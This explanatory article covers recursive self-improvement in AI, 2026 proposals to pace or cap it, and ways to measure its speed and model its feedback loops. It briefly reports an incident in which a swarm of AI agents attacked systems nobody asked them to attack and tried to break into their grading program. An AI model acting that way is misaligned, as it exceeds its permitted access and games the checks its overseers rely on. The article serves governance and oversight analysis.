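# Agreeing a limit on the pace of recursive self-improvement in AI

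## What recursive self-improvement is and why its pace became an issue

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to building their own successors. In full RSI, no human takes part. In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in every such activity could also design better machines than people can. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularizing the term RSI, and *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) reprints Yudkowsky's 2007 description of a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and modify itself.

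Today, a language model writes software, selects training data, runs experiments and traces errors for a company that is training a later model, rather than rewriting its own program overnight. Trishan Panch, who teaches at Harvard's school of public health, defines the modern sense of recursive self-improvement in roughly this way in Ta Nea's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). The loop runs through the whole company, including its staff and data centers. Its speed depends on how much of the work AI can do and on what happens to the remaining work.

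### From assistant to full automation

At the lowest grade, AI assists a person who decides what to do and how to do it, and hands over pieces of the work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its own research in *When AI builds itself*. It dates this stage to 2023–2025, when staff copied snippets of code out of a chatbot. Coding agents that edit whole files came next, and then agents that run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents.

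At the middle grade, AI leads a task and a person supervises. Anthropic counts a task as led by Claude when the model can complete most of it from a high-level prompt. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reports that, by this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026. Inc. Russia, citing a letter by the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, reports that the share was below 1% in February. OpenAI, which like Anthropic was assessing its own work, described something similar in September, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

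One experiment shows what leading a task means in practice. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-size models.

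Full RSI would remove those last human contributions. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), proposes a taxonomy of the activities that bear on RSI and places today's systems well short of the top. AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, also says that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. So the middle grade exists for part of the work at some companies, but full RSI does not. Undisclosed systems may be more advanced, since companies use their strongest models internally for months before release.

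Other scales divide the same range into more levels. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a September preprint in which researchers in China proposed five. People lead development at the lower levels. At higher levels, the system finds its own weaknesses and decides how to address them, and eventually it improves its own method of improvement. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AIs generating ever better AIs by themselves is nonsense, because a system would also have to enhance its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

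Bentley's objection bears on full RSI. It does less against the claim that partial automation already speeds things up, and a rule from computing called Amdahl's law, which Anthropic applies to its own organization, helps to separate the two. The parts of a process that have not sped up cap the speed of the whole. Suppose AI takes over a fraction *p* of the working time and does that part *s* times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

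1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With illustrative values of *p* = 0.9 and *s* = 10, the factor is about 5.3. Even an infinitely fast AI could not raise it above 10, because the human tasks would still take a tenth of the original time. At *p* = 1 that cap disappears, and the pace depends only on the AI and its computing power. Anthropic's figure that Claude writes more than 80% of its merged code is not a value of *p*, since writing code is only part of the work. Anthropic has already run into the cap, as human review became the bottleneck once Claude produced more code. The formula also shows why people who want to limit the pace worry so much about the last human tasks, even those that look small.

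### One term, several meanings

The Los Angeles Times found that some developers speak of recursive self-improvement (RSI) whenever AI output feeds back into model improvement, while others use the term only when AI does the improving fully autonomously. Anthropic has used both senses. In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic defined RSI as a system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote that "we are not there yet". In September, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the term for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. A reader who missed the change of definition would wrongly conclude that the industry had begun fully autonomous self-improvement over the summer. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that quotes Amodei at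 length, reports that by November he was calling the narrower sense "full" recursive self-improvement and saying that current AI could not yet achieve it.

Journalists and officials are divided in the same way. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, uses RSI to mean AI building better versions of itself without human guidance, while the programmer Willison (2026) uses it to mean AI systems helping to train their successors. The AI Security Institute calls the growing delegation of research to AI "AI R&D automation" and reserves "RSI" for the full automation of research.

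Part of the reason is that the process has no clear starting point. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. On that view, a mild form of RSI has been happening for years. Critics also suspect commercial motives. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech on a "hype train" and notes that Anthropic's June warning came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. That timing is a reason to want figures from outside the company, though it doesn't show that the company's own figures are wrong.

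The effect of a limit depends on which meaning of RSI it uses. A rule against RSI in the broad sense would cover ordinary coding assistants, while a rule against only full RSI would ban something nobody yet does and leave the acceleration towards it unrestricted. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in his own name, raises the first problem. It supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, but warns that alarm about RSI may lead to policies against using AI to improve AI at all.

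### Pacing, pausing and banning

Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) says that this does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to align a model (make its behavior match what people intend) and safeguard it, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

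A pause stops frontier development for a period. Anthropic lists the terms it needs: what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Pacing can partly do without these terms. A ban has no end date and usually names a kind of system. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, and Casar repeated the demand on the evening Amodei's November essay appeared, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports.

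Public discussion often confuses calling for a pause with wanting the option to pause. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company was urging an industrywide pause. Favaro and Clark had made the weaker claim that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow down or pause. Anthropic expected to use that option only if others near the frontier verifiably did so too.

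In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. The blogger TheZvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the first reason seems to concern a pause by America alone, and asks whether Amodei would favor an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. This is a fair point, because fear of being overtaken is no argument against a pause that rivals also observe. Amodei's case against a universal pause therefore has to rest on his other two reasons, and TheZvi finds no explanation for the claim that AI can be built safely.

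The case for slowing down depends on what researchers could do with the extra time. Amodei thinks that calls for a slowdown in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous systems. He thinks current models can do both, which makes them worth studying. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

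### The calls of 2026

In *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on 4 June, Favaro and Clark invited policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies to work out how a slowdown might function. They committed Anthropic to research on systems that would let developers verify one another's restraint, but did not ask any legislature for a law. Scientific American found the proposal short on specifics, and Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down.

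In July employees of the frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One version lists 1,171 names, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, put the number above 1,300. The statement's only request is that the United States support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. It does not specify a rate, or a date or level of capability at which slowing should begin. The signatories' premise is that the world lacks the means to hold the whole frontier to any chosen pace, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

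That modesty probably helped gather signatures, since people who doubted that a slowdown was needed yet could still sign. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a policy group in Washington, nevertheless find three implicit claims in the text: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and having the option to slow down is a good way to address them. They call for "low-regret" measures now, ones that would do little harm if the fears proved overblown. Some signatories wanted to move sooner than the statement required. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added a personal comment that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government becomes involved.

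Amodei's September essay went further and set out a plan. He gave two reasons for writing. AI progress had accelerated drastically since about the summer, driven mainly by AI's own part in the work. And in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to break into the program that graded them. A swarm with the same faults and greater capabilities, he argued, could cause catastrophic damage. His plan has three steps:

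1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives a team of independent assessors continuing access similar to an employee's. The assessors check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess both finished models and the way the company trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors, so governments would have to support it.
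3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones as far as they can, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

The first step is meant to make the others verifiable, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reported the same day that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to do the same. The September essay had already mentioned a "speed limit" on RSI, but only as a possible subject for global talks.

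Pressure to limit the pace grew in November, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Christiano (2026), a board member of the OpenAI Foundation speaking for himself, also added to the pressure. He argued in the lecture series *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that developers should probably slow down immediately, until they have the security and governance to slow down more later.

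On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, and this time he asked for legislation. The fourth of his five proposed principles is a speed limit to prevent full RSI. It would require a waiting period, possibly 60 to 90 days, before a powerful new model may help build its successors. The fifth is pacing the frontier as a whole. The two are separate measures, since a government could slow the use of AI in research without limiting capability gains from other sources, such as larger data centers, or do the reverse.

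### The position in early December 2026

A limit would need frontier developers, national governments and independent evaluators. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, control the models and nearly all of the evidence. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much of the developers' research AI now does, or on how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs. National governments can make a limit binding and negotiate with one another. The United States matters most here because the July signatories addressed its government, and China is the intended counterpart in American proposals. Independent evaluators, such as METR, would report whether companies are complying. TheZvi doubts that they can do so yet, because companies that have let evaluators in still withhold some access to protect their intellectual property.

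No jointly agreed limit is in force. Anthropic has set its own limit and now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to build successors, which is much shorter than the wait its chief executive wants the law to require. It has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI says it does not know how to reach full RSI safely, but it still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Google has released four frontier models since mid-October, by Freedom Bunker's count. Britain's AI Security Institute warned the prime minister on 30 November that automated research could speed up AI progress substantially in 2027. The institute plans to publish draft voluntary standards for the industry within weeks, according to Inc. Russia.

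## Ways to define the pace

*Pacing the Frontier* left open what a limit should measure. A limit could apply to the level, rate or acceleration of AI capability. The level is how capable the best model is at a given moment. The rate, or pace, is how much that level rises in a year. The acceleration is the change in the rate.

Limiting the level, rate or acceleration of AI capability does not limit the other two. The research institute Epoch AI scores models on an index, where GPT-4 (March 2023) stands at about 126 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. If a law capped the level at 200, a developer could get there as fast as it liked. If the law capped the rate at 15 points a year, the developer could eventually reach any level. A developer that gained 30 points every year would comply with a rule against acceleration, since its rate would never change. Someone who fears one particular ability, such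 as help with designing weapons, has reason to want a cap on the level, while the rate matters more to someone who fears that safety research will fall behind. Acceleration is the best of the three to watch for signs of recursive self-improvement, since a working self-improvement loop should make the rate climb.

The usual way to express acceleration is a ratio:

acceleration factor = present pace / baseline pace

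One way to define the pace is as a multiple of a baseline, which is the pace of some past period. At 2x, two years of baseline progress happen in one year. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set one of its own safety thresholds at 2x. Because the multiple has no units, people can use it to compare progress on measures with different units. But the multiple alone doesn't show the baseline or the new pace. For example, 2x a baseline of 7 points a year is 14 points a year, which is slower than 1x a baseline of 15.

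### Gain on a capability index

A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Researchers need one because, according to Epoch AI, individual benchmarks tend to saturate (the best models get nearly everything right) within one to three years. Epoch's index combines nearly 40 benchmarks, so models from 2023 and 2026 can be compared on the same scale even if they were tested on mostly different benchmarks.

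The statistics come from educational testing. For a mathematics index that it placed on the same scale, Epoch modeled the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly as

σ(*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the actual results. Epoch then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

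A point is therefore only one twentieth of the distance between those two models. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. A limit of 15 points a year could therefore be much stricter on some parts of the scale than on others.

The index captures broad progress across companies and years well, but its choice of tasks is a weakness. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight growth curves on each of four measures. Progress had accelerated on three: the index, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can train directly for success. The fourth measure, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools,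 showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the change. Progress was two to three times faster among reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, than among other models. But several curves fitted the data almost equally well, and Epoch could not determine a precise rate, which makes it harder to write one into an agreement.

A developer could meet a limit on a capability index by shifting its training toward skills the index leaves out. If the limit counted only released models, the developer could also hold back its best ones. Anthropic's unreleased models show that its rate of progress has changed, but Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could argue that, apart from one jump, it had not.

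### Choosing the baseline

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. The earlier pace was therefore 15 / 1.9, or about 8 points a year. Suppose a developer now gains 30 points a year. Its acceleration factor depends on the period chosen for comparison:

| Baseline period | Points a year | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
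| After April 2024 | 15 | 2x |
| Before April 2024 | 7.9 | 3.8x |
| March 2023 to April 2024 only | 1.35 | 22x |

The last row shows a deliberately bad baseline. In the thirteen months after GPT-4 appeared, the best score in Epoch's table rose from 125.8 to 127.25, a gain much smaller than the uncertainty in GPT-4's score alone, which ranges from 114.6 to 132.7. No one proposes this baseline, but someone could easily choose a short window around a slow year, either by mistake or to mislead.

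Both serious candidates for the baseline have a flaw. The later one already includes one doubling of the pace, so a limit of 1x would make that doubling permanent. The earlier one rests on poorer data, and Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023. Dividing the record into two periods is also a simplification, since Epoch AI has noted that real accelerations may be more continuous than a method that looks for a single break assumes. METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline for Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the current pace look faster by comparison.

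A rolling baseline, such as "the previous two years", would be worse than either. A developer that jumped to 30 points a year and stayed there would be back at 1x after two years without having slowed down.

The parties also have to agree whose models form the baseline, because a company that had lagged behind could break a limit on its own acceleration merely by catching up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a disagreement over Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Mythos looked like six months of progress in two on Anthropic's version of the index, but on trend when outsiders converted the score to Epoch's scale. Todd suspected that the two indices contain different tasks, but a reader replied that both charts used Anthropic's data and that the conversion was meant to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. If so, Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's own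 trend but in line with the industry's. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a similar gap in a later estimate by METR, which falls from 1.9x for Anthropic to 1.4x when it includes every developer's models.

### Growth of time horizons

A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to models, and fits a curve of success against human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

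The choice of success rate can greatly affect the measured pace. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a record in December 2025. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. An agreement based on the 50% horizon would have registered a large gain from this model, compared with almost none under the 80% horizon.

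Horizons grow by multiplication, so doublings per year is a natural unit for their pace. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, the pace rises from about 1.7 doublings a year (12/7) to 3 (12/4), an acceleration factor of 1.75x. A negotiator who compared yearly growth instead would find horizons multiplying by 8 rather than by 3.3, and could claim a factor of 2.4x from the same data. An agreement would have to state which calculation it uses.

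Time horizons and a capability index can also show different changes in pace. Epoch found that progress sped up in 2024 by 90% on its own index, starting in April, but by only 40% on METR's time horizons, starting in October. A limit of 1.5 times the earlier pace would therefore have been exceeded on Epoch's index but not on METR's horizons.

This measure is attractive because it describes how much work a person can hand over, which is close to what matters for automated research. But the test tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites differences that METR itself lists: software scores every task automatically, no other agents are involved, and few tasks penalize mistakes or require careful use of a scarce resource. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds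 evidence from inside OpenAI, where the 80% horizon on real research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is evidence against using the chart to forecast real work. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that models are improving quickly on METR's tasks, but a limit based only on those tasks would restrict progress that few people fear.

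A developer could satisfy a horizon limit without slowing down by making its models cheaper and faster, or by running thousands of them in parallel, since neither lengthens the tasks that one model can finish. It could also submit a model for testing with poor supporting software to lower its score. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that results depend on such details of the setup, which already makes scores hard to compare.

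### When tests reach their ceiling

Under the formula behind the mathematics index, a gain in ability raises scores less as a test becomes too easy. For a question with *a* = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one more unit of ability raises that to 73%. For a model four units above the difficulty, the same gain raises the chance from 98.2% to 99.3%. A few faulty questions can hide a change that small. A composite index puts off this problem only while somebody keeps supplying harder tests.

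In 2026, METR's tasks became too easy to measure the best models precisely. Its method needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved some of the hardest in the set. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a central estimate of 12 hours for the model's time horizon, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The previous leader, GPT-5.2, had come out two months earlier with a central estimate of about 6 hours. Even if that figure were exactly right, the change between the two models could be anything from a slight decline to almost three and a half doublings. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", and Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of those months might be real or a statistical artifact.

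By April the longest measured horizon was about 17 hours, and Globaia notes that METR flags measurements above 16 hours as less reliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to automated research were also becoming harder to measure.

A task set's ceiling can make a fast developer appear to have stopped, and noise near the ceiling can make a steady one appear to exceed the limit. Adding harder tasks helps, but it can also change estimates of past progress. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, its estimate of how fast time horizons had been growing went up. If parties had agreed a limit before then, the revision would have changed their baseline.

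### Share of research work done by AI

A limit could apply to the share of AI research that is automated instead of to test scores, since automation is the cause that worries people. This share might rise before any index does. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August is one such share.

It is less clear whether the percentage should be of tasks, working hours, lines of code or decisions, which would all give different answers. Kwa (2026), of METR, looked at code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but coding is only part of a researcher's job. Assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa found that standard economic models all put the increase in a researcher's effective output from coding agents alone above 2x. He adds that others at METR disagree.

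Output per researcher can rise faster than the pace of progress, because experiments need computing power as well as people. Todd estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Progress can also be faster than normal when AI does only a small share of the research. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's February risk report had overlooked the possibility that progress might accelerate substantially before AI fully automates research.

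Under Amdahl's law, capping AI's share of the working time at one half would also cap the speed-up at 2x, but only for a fixed body of work. A developer could keep the share constant and still speed up by hiring more staff or buying more chips. It could also avoid counting a task as one that AI "leads" by having a person sign off every plan, even if that person approves everything within seconds.

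Some of the fourteen metrics that Chan and colleagues propose for automated research would make relabeling harder. One is the fraction of research spending that goes to computing power. This fraction should rise as machines replace labor, but it also rises when chips become more expensive. Another metric is an automatic record of how researchers spend their time, and a third is a list of the actions that AI systems may take without human approval.

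### Time between model generations

One way to define the pace is by the time between model generations, since each generation is one round of recursive self-improvement. A model can help build its successor only once it exists, so longer gaps between generations mean fewer rounds in a year. Dates are also much simpler to agree on than points on an index.

The time between generations doesn't show how large each step is. A developer that gains 5 points every two months and one that gains 15 points every six months are both moving at 30 points a year. A rule requiring six months between generations would block the first but not the second, and the first could comply just by saving up its improvements for one larger step every six months.

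Companies also choose what to call a generation. Claude Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 by less than three months, and Mythos came two months later. These could be counted as three generations or only two. Release dates are even less reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs ended in July, in August–September and in September–October. A rule that counted public releases would have missed all three. A usable rule would have to date each model from the end of training or first internal use, and define how much further training creates a new model.

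Frequent releases can distort the other measures too. When the same improvement comes in many small steps rather than a few large ones, the record score rises earlier, which can look like faster progress. Epoch checked for this effect by drawing straight lines between successive records, and still found an acceleration.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

None of these quantities separates AI's contribution from that of bigger data centers, new staff or better data. AI-attributable acceleration is the part that the use of AI in research has caused. As a share of the whole, it is

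(present pace − pace without AI) / (present pace − baseline pace).

Suppose the baseline is 15 points a year, the present pace is 30, and without AI the developer would now be gaining 20. AI then accounts for 10 of the 15 extra points, or two thirds. The baseline and the present pace can be measured, but nobody can observe the pace without AI. If the easier discoveries have run out, researchers working without AI might now gain only 10 points a year, which is less than the baseline. AI would then account for 20 points, more than the entire increase. A developer could also hold steady at 15 points a year, showing no acceleration, while relying heavily on AI to maintain that pace.

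The cleanest way to estimate the missing number is an experiment that randomly assigns who may use AI. METR tried this with open-source programmers. In early 2025, AI made their tasks take 19% longer. In METR's February 2026 update, a group of the same programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more, and new recruits took 4% less. METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI tend to drop out of the experiment. Bowley (2026) reports in *METR's developer productivity research* that programmers now rely on AI so heavily that many refuse to join a group that must work without it. Finding a comparison group therefore gets harder as AI becomes more important to the work. Even a perfect trial of individual tasks would not show how much faster the whole company moves.

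Asking people is easier but less reliable. When METR (2026) surveyed workers in May about how AI had changed the value of their work, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects its staff had in mind its earlier finding that the speed-up people perceive differs from the one they get.

The remaining method is to rule out other causes. Todd considered several for the jump at Mythos and found two most plausible. One was a fluke or Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and the other was an unusually large training run. A longer record makes some such explanations easier to rule out. Rodriguez recounts that METR ruled out computing power as the source of Anthropic's later acceleration, and judged that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how much computing power a developer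 needs to reach a fixed score. If that amount halves in a year, methods have become twice as efficient. This separates better methods from more computing power, but people and AI may both have contributed to the methods.

A limit on the total pace of progress would not require working out how much of it is due to AI, but it would also restrain progress made without AI's help. A limit on only the acceleration due to AI would target recursive self-improvement more directly, but settling any dispute over compliance would require an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI, which cannot be observed. One clue would be how much of models' improvement traces back to AI-generated ideas, but Sarma and colleagues found that developers do not systematically report this.

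## When a pace is too fast

Knowing how fast AI is improving does not settle how fast it should improve. For that, people need a reason to think that speed itself does harm. The argument for a limit rests on four premises:

1. Automating AI research speeds up AI progress.
2. The speed-up may feed itself, because a better AI is also a better AI researcher.
3. Safety work and public institutions speed up less than AI capability does.
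4. Companies and governments would use extra time well.

Each premise has serious critics, and someone can accept the first two and still oppose a limit.

### How much automation speeds up research

According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University, some observers see today's tools as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see AI assistance as no less mundane than replacing paper with spreadsheets. By Todd's estimate, a useful tool may raise the overall pace only slightly, and *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, puts the speed-up of AI progress at only about 1.15x.

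Salvaggio argues that recent gains in code and mathematics do not imply progress in the other abilities that self-improvement needs. He attributes much of the recent progress to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's answers and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. This method suits code and mathematics. To show what agents still lack, he cites an experiment from the summer in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but ignored feedback and continued with approaches that had obviously failed.

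Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Agents that are copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to converge on the same tasks and ideas. He argues that without fresh input, the loop resembles a microphone picking up sound from its own speaker.

Like Bentley's objection, the NeurIPS experiment counts against full RSI more than against partial automation, because a company can leave the hypotheses to its staff and still move faster if AI does the engineering. A company's loop also takes in outside information, since agents run experiments and the results contain information that no model generated. Salvaggio's objection is still strong where results are slow to arrive or hard to judge.

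METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled suggests that 1.15x is now too low for at least one company. Fist and Khan say the evidence on today's speed-up is unclear, but they cite a simple METR forecast in which AI takes over more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. A small speed-up now would therefore do little to reassure someone setting rules for the next few years.

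### When the speed-up feeds itself

A one-time speed-up would be easier to live with than one that keeps growing. Economists study the difference with a simple model of research, in which software improves at the proportional rate

*g* = *k* × *R*^*a* × *A*^(−*b*).

Here *A* is software quality, or roughly how much AI capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power, *R* is research effort, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *a* describes how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if additional researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* describes how much harder improvements become once researchers have made the easy ones.

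As long as people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does all of it, better software lets the same chips run a larger or more capable workforce. In the simplest case *R* is proportional to *A*, so the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*a* − *b*). Growth accelerates when *a* exceeds *b*, stays steady when they are equal, and slows when *b* is larger.

If *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next four take 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 and 6.9 months. Under the formula, infinitely many doublings would happen in less than eight years, so it must fail at some point. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers the case where each round of improvement needs some minimum time. Growth then stops accelerating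 and settles at a steady rate, but that rate is set by machines and is far higher than any people achieved alone.

Two other limits can take effect much earlier. The first is computing power. AI researchers need chips for their experiments, and the supply of chips doesn't grow just because the software gets better. If effort depends equally on AI labor and on a fixed amount of computing power for experiments, *R* grows only as the square root of *A*, and the pace slowly declines instead of accelerating. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but that gain disappears if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs.

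The second limit is work that AI cannot do. Under Amdahl's law, this work caps how much effort can increase. Near that cap, better software adds almost nothing to *R*, while new ideas keep getting harder to find.

| Case, with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4 | Growth rate varies as | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Effort rises in proportion to software quality | *A*^0.2 | 13% less time |
| Effort depends half on fixed computing power | *A*^(−0.1) | 7% more time |
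| Effort has reached a cap set by human tasks | *A*^(−0.4) | 32% more time |

Neither limit has to be permanent. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* finds that automation can offset diminishing returns through two feedback loops. Advances in one field make research in other fields more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. An AI company that earns more can buy more chips, and it can use its models for the remaining human tasks.

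### What the estimates show

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, assess whether *a* exceeds *b*. Their paper comes from GovAI, an AI governance research group, and its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They use estimates of *a*/*b* from the history of three subfields of AI research. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all in the range that implies acceleration, but the 90% intervals for two of the subfields extend below 1, one as far as 0.38.

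With the average values, *a* = 1.40 and *b* = 1.01, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. With values of 0.6 and 0.4, this would take about 31 months from the same starting point, even though their ratio is slightly higher. This is because the ratio determines whether growth accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between *a* and *b*. Both values are very uncertain, so any date is unreliable. Chan and colleagues add that the historical data come from years when computing power was also growing fast, which probably made software research look more productive than it would be with a fixed stock of chips.

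The feedback loop can also start before AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration that AI can keep up without growth in human labor, computing power or other outside inputs. They estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which puts the ratio of their growth rates at 1. They find that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's capability index. For the loop to sustain itself, those points must roughly double research effort, so each point must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

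They then compare this threshold with a rough estimate of what has happened. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI still had almost no effect on engineering. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, which is below the 15% threshold, and the true rate is probably lower because the engineers' figure is probably too high. At 15% a point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive.

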